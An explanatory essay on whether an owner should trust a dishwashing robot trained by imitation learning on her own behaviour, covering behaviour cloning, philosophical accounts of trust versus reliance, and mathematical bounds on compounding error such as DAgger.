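# Whether to trust a robot trained on your own behaviour

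## What a robot trained on your behaviour is, and the argument for trusting it

A robot trained on a person's behaviour is controlled by software that was trained on recordings of what that person did. Roboticists call this imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, and apply it to household robots, cars and software agents that operate a computer. A person performs a task, and a training procedure searches for a rule that would have produced much the same movements, whereas in the older approach a programmer writes out the steps. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, that demonstrating a task is sometimes easier and safer than programming it or having the robot learn it by trial and error.

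Digital Trends reported in *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* that Flourish Robots opened pre-orders on 29 September 2026 for a $3,555 home robot that uses this method. Owners teach it a chore by demonstrating the chore with a phone, and the company's list of chores includes loading the dishwasher. The first batch is 50 units, with deliveries due from December.

Loading a dishwasher is a good running example because people have firm and conflicting habits about it. *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls it a canonical case of personal preference, and counts 10,080 possible preferences (2 × 7!) based on seven types of dish and a choice of which rack to fill first.

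### From recording to use

Suppose an owner wants her robot to load the dishwasher the way she does. She starts by making demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task that serve as training examples. In research laboratories, the person usually steers the robot itself through the task. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, taught a human-sized robot to load a dishwasher this way. The robot's arm followed a virtual-reality controller while the operator pressed a trigger, and other controls closed the fingers. The robot had to slide a plate to the edge of a table (a thin plate is impossible to grasp from above), pick it up, pass it from one hand to the other and push it into the rack. Each recording pairs the robot's sensor readings (images from three cameras and the positions of the joints) with the movement the operator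 commanded at that moment.

Qi and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations. *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (2025) reports 138 for a longer chore, in which the robot crosses from the living room to the kitchen and ends by putting bowls in a dishwasher. Those demonstrations averaged 210 seconds each, for a total of about eight hours of recording for one chore.

Such recordings show how a person steers a robot to load dishes, which is probably slower and clumsier than how she loads them herself. She steers the robot instead of demonstrating by hand because, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, human and robot bodies differ, so a robot may be unable to carry out the actions a person demonstrates with her own hands.

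Training turns the recordings into a policy: the learned rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. In behaviour cloning, the most direct method, engineers train the policy to predict the action the recorded person took in each situation. The version that Qi and colleagues describe measures the policy's error at one recorded moment as

L = ‖π(o) − a‖²

where o is what the sensors registered, a is the action the person commanded, and π(o) is the action the policy would have produced. A computer then adjusts the numbers inside the policy, which is usually a neural network, to make this error small across all the recordings. Nothing in the formula refers to clean dishes, unbroken glasses or a satisfied owner. Closeness to the recorded action is all it measures.

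People rarely make exactly the same movement twice, and training a policy to minimise average squared error handles that badly. Suppose a mug already stands in the rack. In half of her recordings the owner brings the plate in 10 centimetres to the left of the mug, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. A policy that always goes left is right half the time and 20 centimetres off the rest of the time, so its average squared error is 200. A policy that goes straight ahead is always 10 centimetres off, so its average squared error is 100. Training therefore favours going straight ahead, into the mug, which she never did. Qi and colleagues work around this with a network that proposes several movements at once (five, for the dishwasher) and a second network that estimates which of them is closest to what the operator did. This helps with this particular fault, but the example shows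 that a policy can have a low error on the recordings without doing what she does, even in a situation she recorded many times.

After training, the robot works in a loop. Its cameras supply images, the policy computes a movement, the robot carries it out, and the cameras supply the next images. The owner no longer provides the right action at any step.

### Whose behaviour is in the copy

So far the example has assumed that the owner made every recording. That is one of three arrangements, and it is a lot of work for one person. *PAIR* (2026), a project on robots that operate household appliances, used 340 demonstrations lasting 5.7 hours in total. A single operator spent about 100 hours recording them, counting failed and repeated attempts. Each usable hour therefore took more than 17 hours of work, and few owners would do that much to have a robot wash their dishes.

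Companies and laboratories therefore often pool the recordings of many people. Some people make these recordings for a living. The Los Angeles Times, in *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), described Fernando Flores, who may pour the same cup of coffee for eight hours a day so that humanoid robots can learn from it. Other recordings come from customers' homes. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter let in a cleaning robot that remote operators steered from the headquarters of its maker, Tau, which keeps its cleaning price low in return for the data. The resulting collections are far larger than an owner could make. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), which deals largely with laundry, has more than 260 times as many hours as *PAIR*. Figure,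 the Californian maker of a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher on video, claims over 1,000 hours of human motion data, according to Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*. Figure also used reinforcement learning in simulation, where a program improves by trial and error against a score, so only part of its robot's behaviour is copied from people.

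The remaining arrangement is a general model adjusted to one person. In *Talk Through It* (2024), the robot arrives with a "factory model" that can follow basic instructions, and the user turns it into a "home model". For *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues trained a general model on 13 hours of recordings from 22 New York homes. In a home the model had not been trained on, a user then demonstrated a task for five minutes, and the model adapted in another fifteen. Flourish's promised half-hour would fit this arrangement better than a copy built from scratch.

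Jain and colleagues adjusted their model even less. They trained it on seven dishwasher preferences, then gave it one demonstration of a new preference, which served as an instruction and left the model's internal numbers unchanged. The preferences in their simulated kitchen came from a script, not real households, though they also had a robot arm put dishes in drawers after one human demonstration. The argument for this kind of teaching goes beyond saving time. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), a study in which care providers teach a robot household tasks over several visits, argues that such teaching would fit the robot to the user's own needs and surroundings without the enormous amount of outside data that general training requires.

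These differences matter for trust. A copy of one person contains only her habits, but it was trained on very little data. A pooled copy was trained on far more, though its owner may have contributed none of it. An adjusted copy mixes her habits with other people's, and she can't easily find out in what proportions. If it grips a wine glass by the stem, that may be her habit or someone else's.

### The argument and its four premises

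The argument for trusting such a robot is that its owner trusts herself with her dishes and the robot does what she does, so she should trust the robot.

It is an attractive argument, because she has a lifetime of evidence about herself and hardly any about a new appliance. Both of its steps, though, carry more than they show. "The robot does what she does" runs together what she did in the recordings, which is all that behaviour cloning aims to match, and what she would do tomorrow with different plates. "She trusts herself" takes in abilities that no recording passes on. When she loads the machine with her own hands she notices if she is unsure of her grip, and if a glass breaks it is she who sweeps it up. Put in full, the argument needs four premises:

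1. The copy does what she would do, also in situations that she never recorded (reliability).
2. What she does is what she would want done (value fidelity).
3. She can tell when either of these fails (transparency).
4. Someone answers to her when it does (accountability).

Reliability is how often a system does a task correctly under stated conditions. For a robot trained on its owner's behaviour, "correctly" means as the owner would have done it, and the conditions have to include her kitchen on an ordinary bad day. The plates in Qi and colleagues' recordings were pink, blue and brown, so a green plate falls outside them, as does a plate slightly beyond the recorded range of positions on the table. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the recorded situations and those the robot encounters in use. The shift can grow during a task. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*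 (2026) describes how an early error may take a robot into a situation the demonstrator rarely encountered, where another error is more likely.

Any measure of how reliably a robot copies its owner also depends on someone deciding which parts of her behaviour matter. Jain and colleagues scored their model in two ways. One score compared how many dishes ended up in each rack with what the demonstrator had placed there, and fell to zero if the model followed the wrong preference, however full the dishwasher was. The other compared the order of the actions. A robot that fills the bottom rack first for an owner who starts at the top can get a perfect first score and a poor second one, and it is up to her whether the order matters.

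Value fidelity is the degree to which a copy acts as the person would want on reflection, rather than as she happened to act. Engineers mostly take it for granted. Gammelli and colleagues note that imitation learning assumes the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, or at least good, and warn that it may perform badly when that behaviour is poor or inconsistent. Suppose the owner was late one morning and put a wooden chopping board in the dishwasher with the plates. The recording shows her putting the board in, but not that she was late or that she regretted it when the board split. Jain and colleagues give two milder cases. A person pulls out a rack before loading it because there is no other way, and puts mugs on top because she likes them there. A recording does not show that the first is a necessity and the second a preference, or that putting the chopping board in was a mistake.

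The gap between how people act and how they want to act is perhaps small for dishes, since most people load a dishwasher more or less as they mean to. It may be wider for driving, since someone who tailgates when in a hurry may not want a machine that does it for him.

Transparency is information that lets a user tell what a system will do, why, and when it is likely to fail. People can trust a dishwasher they cannot see into partly because thousands of other households run the same one, and its faults have had time to become known. A policy taught by one owner is unique to her, so nobody has tested it, even if the maker tested the general model carefully. The buyer of a Flourish 1 starts with even less information. Digital Trends noted that the announcement did not establish which dishes the robot can handle safely, how often a person has to step in, or how it copes when things have moved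 since the lesson.

Accountability means that someone must answer for what the system does and repair it. This is harder to settle when the owner teaches the robot herself, because the maker can blame her recordings and she can blame the maker's general model. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), an interviewer asked Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, how to know who is to blame when a person and a learning robot get something wrong together. Dey said she would first assume that the robot had failed to follow or anticipate what the person needed, because it is still learning. That is a sensible guess at the cause, but it doesn't settle who owes the owner a replacement if the robot breaks a glass.

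If the copy always did what she would do, and she always did what she would want, the argument would need only its first two premises, and she would have no use for warnings or for anyone to complain to. But she cannot know that both premises hold without exception, least of all in situations that have not come up yet. Transparency and accountability limit the damage when either premise fails. How much of each she needs depends on the stakes. If the robot breaks a plate, replacing it afterwards may be enough, but a remedy after the fact is plainly not enough for a car at speed. It also depends on whether she wants to trust the robot or only to rely on it, which means acting on the expectation that it will perform. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance.

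Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Philosophers ask whether trust in a machine makes sense, and the answer affects what accountability would have to include. Mathematical work on how a copy's errors grow concerns reliability, and work on how far behaviour reveals what a person wants concerns value fidelity. Some experimenters have driven people around using a recording of their own driving, which comes close to testing value fidelity alone because a replay can differ little from the original. Others test reliability by comparing computer models of individuals with the individuals themselves. Others measure whether people's trust follows a system's actual performance, which depends on how much they can tell about the system. Laboratory tests of robots cover reliability, and also transparency when researchers check failure warnings and explanations. Observations of cars,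 homes and workplaces show reliability outside the laboratory. They are also the main source on accountability in practice, because who pays and who repairs seldom comes up before there are customers.

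## Philosophical arguments: trust, reliance and whether a machine can be trusted

### Disappointment and betrayal

Most philosophical work on trusting machines starts from a distinction that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and merely relying on them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. Her example is a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. Customers with nowhere else to shop still rely on it. They may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed.

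Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by what people can fairly feel when things go wrong. According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have felt disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. He had never agreed to keep time for them. But a friend he had promised to meet on the walk would have had a legitimate complaint.

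Later writers often reduce Baier's distinction to the rule that people feel disappointed when reliance fails but betrayed when trust does. Baier's own wording is milder: trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most of the literature for ignoring the possibility of being let down. The milder wording suits household robots better, because "betrayal" is too strong a word for a chipped glass. If a friend chips a glass by loading the dishwasher carelessly, the owner feels let down, and for Baier that is enough to show that she trusted him.

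Baier distinguishes goodwill from a person's dependable habits, which support only reliance. Behaviour cloning trains a robot to match someone's recorded movements, so it reproduces these habits. On Baier's account, the robot's owner can therefore rely on it, much as Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, but the robot lacks the goodwill that a friend would trust.

Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, something A values and B has some discretion in looking after. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. An alarm clock has no discretion, but a learned robot has something like it, because it has to do something with a dish that appears in none of its recordings. Baier observes that normal people pick up cues about where their discretion ends.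 The robot has only what its training happens to imply, so this part of her analysis fits it less neatly.

### Rival accounts of the extra element

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as accepting being vulnerable to someone and relying on their competence and willingness. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

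Basing trust on goodwill is problematic even between people. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones tried to repair the account in 1996 by adding that we expect the trusted person to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, but she later abandoned the account. Goodwill is too narrow a condition if it means friendly feeling, and it explains very little if it covers every positive motive. A dishwashing robot has neither friendly feelings nor positive motives. O'Neill's example still supports the case for extending trust to machines, because it shows that trust does not require warm feeling.

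Holton argued in 1994 that to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", which means treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed. This places the difference between trust and reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts, rather than in the person trusted. An owner can take this stance towards her robot, and may get angry with it when it drops a plate. But critics reply that being ready to feel betrayed does not justify the feeling. If a friend fails to turn up because his train broke down, she would be wrong to feel betrayed. Feeling betrayed by a robot would never be justified unless something about the robot made it answerable to her.

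Katherine Hawley proposed that commitments provide the justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of someone who has come to depend on another person for lunch. This is reliance as long as the other person has made no commitment to provide it. If the two regularly eat together, and one describes tomorrow's meal while the other says how much she looks forward to it, a commitment begins to form, and she can expect an apology if she goes hungry. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. The commitment can be implicit or even unwelcome, and may come with a role.

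Hawley's account also explains distrust, which she takes to be more than a decision not to rely on someone. A colleague will probably be hurt to learn that others distrust her for no good reason, but she need not mind if they don't rely on her because she is busy. An owner who keeps her crystal glasses away from the robot does not insult anyone, which is some evidence that the robot is not the kind of thing that can be trusted or distrusted in Hawley's sense.

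Her account also has a counterexample, described by Andrew Kirton. An enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed. If he really had trusted them, it is possible to trust someone to act against a commitment. The case has little bearing on robots, though, because the sailor was counting on the rescuers to see that their orders made no sense that day.

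Russell Hardin's account seems to require less of the trusted party. In his view, people are trustworthy when they want to keep a relationship going and therefore make the other person's interests part of their own, which he calls encapsulated interest. A robot has no interest in keeping its owner, but its manufacturer does if it hopes to sell her another robot. The standard objection to Hardin uses the example of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him well only because he likes to daydream about them. He has a reason to keep them and serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew the reason. A manufacturer that looks after its customers chiefly because it wants recordings from inside their homes would raise a similar doubt.

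All these accounts assume that only something like an agent can be trusted. Nguyen rejects this assumption in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describing a second form of trust in which a person relies on something and has stopped asking whether it will hold. When he crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, he relies on the ground but does not trust it, so he tests each step. On a pavement he walks and thinks about other things. Beginners at rock climbing often know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, yet cannot stop worrying. One training method has them jump off just above their last anchor, again and again, until falling bores them. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, and the practice helps them stop questioning it.

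Nguyen explains how an object could betray someone by comparing it to the body. People speak of being betrayed by shaking hands or a failing memory. Hands make no promises, but they are supposed to work as part of the person, who feels alienated from them when they stop. Nguyen argues that the same holds for objects that people have built into what they do. He would be annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed, but he would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed. He grants that objects can't be morally criticized, and he reports that many philosophers of trust find it bizarre to talk of trusting the ground.

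They may be wrong about ordinary usage. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also holds that people really trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to bear their weight. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and one's own senses that anyone must have before they can form justified beliefs. That seems a poor description of an adult meeting a new robot, since she already has many beliefs she can use to check it.

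Another doubt concerns the whole formula that trust is reliance plus something else. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that people rely on things for practical reasons, and that trust does not respond to such reasons. For example, a broken wrist gives an owner an excellent reason to rely on her robot tonight but no reason to trust it.

She can come to trust a learned robot by Nguyen's standard, and does so on the evening she stops checking the rack. Whether she should trust it is a separate question. Nguyen warns against what he calls technological gullibility, the habit of making any new device part of one's life before thinking about what it changes.

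### Can a machine be trusted?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the clearest case against the idea that a machine can be trusted. Ryan was arguing against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He lists five components of trust between people: the person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, is vulnerable if they don't, may feel betrayed if they don't, and thinks the other acts from goodwill or a sense of what they ought to do. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan acknowledges a "rational" account, on which trust is only a prediction that something will perform. AI fully meets that account, but he argues that it describes reliance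 rather than trust.

Joshua Hatherley reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. According to Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), he holds that we rely on someone when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge what they ought to do. We can only judge what someone ought to do if they can have obligations.

The best reply to both is that they hold machines to a standard that philosophers have not settled for people. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every account of trust between people has counterexamples, so none is a safe basis for ruling machines out, and applying any of them to machines needs a defence. This weakens Ryan's argument but does not defeat it. Despite their differences, accounts based on goodwill, commitment and encapsulated interest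 all require the trusted party to have motives or obligations of its own, which a dishwashing robot lacks.

Critics have also argued that talk of trusting AI does harm. Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, expects companies to escape liability by blaming a system's supposed autonomy. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that such talk could erode the deeper trust that patients place in doctors. Philosophical argument alone cannot confirm these predictions about what people will do. Bryson's prediction is easy to believe for a robot taught by its owner, because the maker can already blame the owner's recordings.

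The philosopher Pepijn Al argues that trust needs a trustee who responds to being trusted. Parents, for example, sometimes lend a teenager the car while suspecting that he may abuse their trust, because they hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. Karen Jones's later work, and that of Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, makes a similar response central to trustworthiness. On these accounts, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. A policy trained by behaviour cloning cannot respond in this way, because given the same images it computes the same movement whether or not the owner is counting on it.

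There are two replies to Al's argument. The first is that an engineer could build a robot that slows down when it detects that nobody is supervising it, so the owner's reliance would change its behaviour. Al could answer that a sensor reading that changes a speed setting is still not a reason that anybody has weighed. The second reply is harder for him to answer. Baier allows that people can trust someone who doesn't know he is being trusted. Nguyen gives the example of a walker on dangerous terrain who follows a stranger and steps exactly where the stranger steps. The stranger may not know that anyone is behind him, and so cannot respond to the walker's trust. If the walker does trust him, responding to trust cannot be essential to every kind of trust. It may still be essential to the kind that parents place in teenagers, which a robot cannot be given.

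Some philosophers argue that machines do have agency, at least in a minimal sense. Georg Starke and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a Berlin door key that users cannot remove without locking the door. Because the key helps to make people lock up, it counts as a minimal agent, and by that standard a learning system surely does too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that something with so little agency can be responsible for what it does. They seem right, since nobody would hold the key responsible for whether the door is locked.

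John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy think machines need to be reliable, but not morally trustworthy. This view is appealing for a dishwasher, since hardly anyone wants a relationship with one. It is harder to apply to a robot that copies a person. A robot that repeated its owner's mistake with the chopping board would be perfectly reliable as a copy, so someone has to decide what the robot is supposed to do before its reliability can be judged. Dorsch and Deroy could accept this and say that people should make that decision.

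The other difficulty is how an owner could know that her robot is reliable. Durán and Pozzi compare two answers. One is to examine how the system works, usually with a second program that produces an explanation. But then someone has to vouch for the second program, perhaps with a third, and so on. The other answer, computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop, is to leave the system closed and judge it by technical tests, the scientific practice behind it and the scrutiny of a wider community. Durán and Pozzi concede that a medical system can count as reliable in this sense and still tell one cancer patient that he is healthy. A policy taught in one kitchen also lacks the wider community's scrutiny, so its owner would have to run her own tests.

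### Obligations without a mind

Hatherley's argument would fail if a machine could have obligations without having a mind. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp try to show that it can by deriving a system's obligations from its function. A heart that pumps weakly is not doing what hearts are supposed to do, even though hearts have no intentions. On their account, a robot designed to load dishes likewise ought to load them, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations.

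This supplies Hatherley's "ought" without requiring goodwill, feelings or promises. The obvious objection is that it is a different "ought", since a blunt knife fails as a knife without wronging the cook. Simion and Kelp can draw good support here from Nguyen, who accepts that the failure is not a moral one but still thinks it justifies a sharper reaction than disappointment, because people build such things into their own activity.

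A less familiar problem with a robot trained on its owner's behaviour is that its function is unclear. If its function is to do what she did, it ought to put the chopping board in the dishwasher, but if it is to clean her kitchenware without damage, it ought to leave the board out. Behaviour cloning optimises for the first, though she presumably bought the robot for the second. We can use the functional account to work out what the robot ought to do once we know its function, but the account alone is not enough to decide between the engineer's description of that function and hers.

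Giacomo Zanotti and his co-authors defend a separate notion of trust in AI, distinct from both trust between people and mere reliance. Durán and Pozzi quote an older argument by Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes, who concluded that any workable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ greatly from the one that applies to people. A word can have two related senses, and a separate notion lets us avoid attributing motives to robots, but it still needs justification. Ferrario asks anyone who thinks that trust in people and trust in machines are two forms of something more basic to say what that basic thing is and how it produces each form. Nguyen's answer is that both are ways of bringing other people and things into one's own activity.

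In earlier work, Ferrario and his colleagues held that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system, in a simple sense, once she relies on it without checking it. Durán and Pozzi objected that people often rely on things without checking them, so it was unclear what the idea of trust added. Ferrario now treats trust as a measurable property of reliance. In his view, people who rely on AI should expect their reliance to be appropriate, to be efficient, and to rest on what the system can do. Trust is the measure of that efficiency. If a robot saves its owner 15 minutes a load but she spends 12 of them checking the rack, she gains three minutes and her trust is low. If a one-minute glance is enough, she gains 14 minutes and her trust is high.

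This account makes trust easy to study and explains why owners want it. But it removes Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, because all reliance now involves some trust. The customers of the poisoned shop trust it a little, and Kant's neighbours trusted him a great deal because they never checked. Ferrario accepts that some philosophers will always want "trust" to mean more than this. Another problem is that an owner who skips the check because she is tired relies on the robot with very little effort, but may be foolish to do so. Efficiency therefore needs Ferrario's other two conditions, which are her main guide to whether to leave the robot alone with her glasses.

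### Trusting the makers instead

Margit Sutrop gives the simplest answer, that the only trust possible in AI is trust in the people who develop it. Sanford Goldberg similarly argues that when an everyday product such as a phone fails, the sense of betrayal is really aimed at the company. Nickel defends a subtler version, in which a doctor who lets a system answer some of her questions gives it part of her own authority. She rightly expects it to work as it should, but its designers are obliged to make it do so, and she trusts them by relying on the system.

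These views fit the accounts of trust between people well. Designers have motives, and companies make commitments in their advertisements and warranties. Hawley's account also covers the people who made the recordings. She says we can trust someone to keep a commitment made to somebody else, as when a parent trusts her daughter's friend to keep a promise to take the daughter home from a party. By the same reasoning, an owner can trust a paid demonstrator she has never met to have poured coffee carefully, because he made that commitment to his employer.

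Nguyen gives two reasons why trust in the builders of a machine learning system cannot account for all the trust that people place in it. First, the builders often do not understand how the system works inside. Second, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, not what the manufacturer intended.

The maker of a robot can answer for the motors, the general model, the training procedure and the warnings in the manual, but it was not present when the owner taught the robot in her kitchen. The more the robot's behaviour comes from her lessons, the less of it the maker has committed itself to, unless it has also promised to catch bad lessons. Trust in the maker is therefore most appropriate for a robot trained on pooled recordings and least appropriate for one that copies a single person. Only the owner could have made a commitment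 about the behaviour she taught. Where the law places liability is a separate question.

### Whether self-trust carries over

That may seem to favour the argument from self-trust. If nobody else vouches for the part of the robot trained on her behaviour, perhaps her trust in herself gives her a reason to trust it.

Nguyen's work offers the best basis for arguing that trust in such a robot can be a form of self-trust. He takes from Edward Hinchman the idea that self-trust holds a person together over time. Someone who decides in the morning to make a chicken stir-fry buys chicken and bok choy in the evening without reconsidering, because she trusts her earlier self to have settled the question. Nguyen thinks trust in others is very similar. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking who entered each item or why.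 If self-trust can extend to a shared list, it could surely extend to a robot trained on what its owner did in her own kitchen.

But the list records decisions, such as when someone noticed that the milk had run out and decided they should buy more, while the robot learned from recordings of movements. Some of those movements, like the one that put the chopping board in with the plates, did not come from a real decision. If she trusts the robot to carry forward her judgement, she assumes it learned judgements that she never made.

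Self-trust of Hinchman's kind also lasts only until something defeats the earlier decision. If a woman decides in the morning to buy chicken for dinner, then hears on the way to the shop that her guest is a vegetarian, she won't buy it. She can follow her morning decision without question because she is there to notice when something has changed. When the robot loads the dishes alone, it follows the earlier decisions of someone who is in another room and not there to notice a change.

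The other accounts of trust give resemblance even less weight. If a clockmaker had built a mechanical Kant that took the same walk at the same minute every day, the neighbours would have lost nothing, because they relied only on his regularity. But a friend whom Kant had promised to meet would have found a machine that had promised him nothing. Kant knew his habits from the inside, so he could have told sooner than anyone if the machine began to depart from them. He would still have had no more reason than the neighbours to credit it with goodwill or a commitment.

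An owner's knowledge of herself is evidence about what an accurate copy of her would do. It supports relying on the robot only to the extent that the copying worked, which she cannot learn by introspection. It also does not provide whatever trust requires beyond reliance. The robot can repeat the movements she made while keeping a resolution, but this does not give it her ability to keep one or to reproach herself for breaking it.

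A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that for dishes she only needs to rely on the robot, as she would on a dishwasher, and that the argument is useful if her self-knowledge helps her predict what the robot will do. This reply gives up the claim that the copy inherits her trust. A risk also remains, because a robot that moves as she does may seem familiar before it has shown that it is reliable, so she may stop checking it too early. This is a conjecture about psychology, but Nguyen's account makes it plausible, since people are least likely to question things that already seem part of themselves.

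### Warranted trust

If resemblance can produce unearned trust, she needs a way to tell whether the robot has earned hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, for example, and well-grounded trust, where the trusted party really is trustworthy. Trust can be one without being the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients' trust was misplaced, even though they had little reason to suspect her.

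In 2021 Alon Jacovi and his co-authors proposed a stricter condition for AI. They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Ferrario similarly says that reliance should result from the properties that make a system worthy of trust. The definition of warranted trust doesn't settle whether trust in a machine involves anything beyond reliance, so Ryan could apply it to reliance and Nguyen to the unquestioning attitude.

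The word "causes" excludes trust that matches a robot's performance only by luck. Suppose the owner trusts her robot because it reaches for plates the way she does, and it happens to be very good at loading them. A clumsier robot with the same reach would have won her trust just as quickly, so the robot's skill did not cause her trust, and the trust is unwarranted. If she trusts it because she watched it handle 50 awkward loads, and would have stopped trusting it had it broken several glasses, the trust is warranted.

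This suggests testing whether people's trust changes when the system's performance changes but its appearance does not. Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but a single score is not enough here, because the same score could come from good performance or from a familiar way of moving. For the owner, the test is whether she would notice if the robot got worse. If steam from the dishwasher slowly fogs its cameras and its grip becomes less certain, but she goes on leaving it alone with the glasses, her trust was not following its performance, even on the evenings when nothing broke.

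## Mathematical results on how a copy's errors grow

An owner deciding whether to trust her robot might first ask how often it gets a movement wrong. The maker could hold back a few of her recordings, train the policy on the rest, and count how often it disagrees with what she did in the held-back recordings. Even a rate as low as one step in a thousand would cover only situations that her own movements led to. When the robot works alone, its movements determine what its cameras see next. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low error on recordings does not guarantee success in use.

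### How one slip leads to another

Suppose a load takes 100 steps, where each step is one choice of movement. At step 20 the robot lets go of a plate slightly too early, and the plate leans across the next slot. The owner always sets her plates upright, so none of her recordings contains a leaning plate. Training reduced the policy's error only in situations from the recordings, so it does not constrain what the policy does with this new image. The robot may lower the next plate onto the edge of the leaning one. Two plates are then out of line, and the next step starts even further from anything she recorded.

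Engineers call this compounding error. It is a distribution shift that the robot causes itself, even though nothing else in the kitchen has changed. Photo-sorting software does not have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph does not affect the next.

### The quadratic bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage compounding errors can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the average rate at which the policy departs from the person's action, measured in the situations the person meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

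J(copy) ≤ J(person) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of the task. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance that a load contains any mistake is at most 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. After the first mistake there is no guarantee at all, so in the worst case the robot gets all 100 steps wrong. Multiplying 0.1 by 100 gives an average of 10 mistaken steps per load. T enters the formula twice because a longer task has more steps at which things can first go wrong and more steps left to spoil afterwards.

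A copy that averages 10 mistakes per load can still look reliable to its owner. It reaches the bound if its mistakes always begin at the first step, in which case nine loads in ten are perfect and the tenth is wrong throughout. An owner who watched five loads would have a 59% chance of seeing no mistakes.

The remedy that other researchers have built on most is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) presented it at a 2011 conference in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The owner records some loads and the engineer trains a policy on them. Then the robot loads the dishwasher itself, and for each situation it gets into, the owner supplies the action she would have taken. The engineer adds these answers to the earlier recordings, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the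 data includes examples of leaning plates and how she would straighten them.

For a policy with error rate ε in the situations that the policy itself reaches, Ross and colleagues prove that

J(copy) ≤ J(person) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. If the cost is simply the number of steps on which the robot departs from what she would do, u is at most 1, and the example gives 0.1 mistaken steps instead of 10.

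This comparison slightly favours DAgger. Its ε is the error rate in situations the robot itself gets into, including awkward ones, where 0.001 is much harder to achieve. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant, which does not grow with the length of the task but could easily be larger than 0.1, and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to T. The two numbers illustrate how the bounds grow and are not forecasts for two actual robots.

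How much DAgger helps also depends on u. The owner can straighten a leaning plate in a step or two, so u is small. If the robot drops a glass, she can't undo the damage, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

People also find it difficult to give good corrections when control constantly switches between their actions and the policy's, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches, takes over when the system gets into an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe. Training on the situations the controller itself reaches is also used outside robotics, and *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that it turns exponential error growth into polynomial growth.

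### What a worst-case bound implies

Ross and Bagnell's worst-case bound is an upper limit on the average. It is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it, so nobody could prove a smaller one from ε and T alone. Loading a dishwasher is not necessarily one of those tasks.

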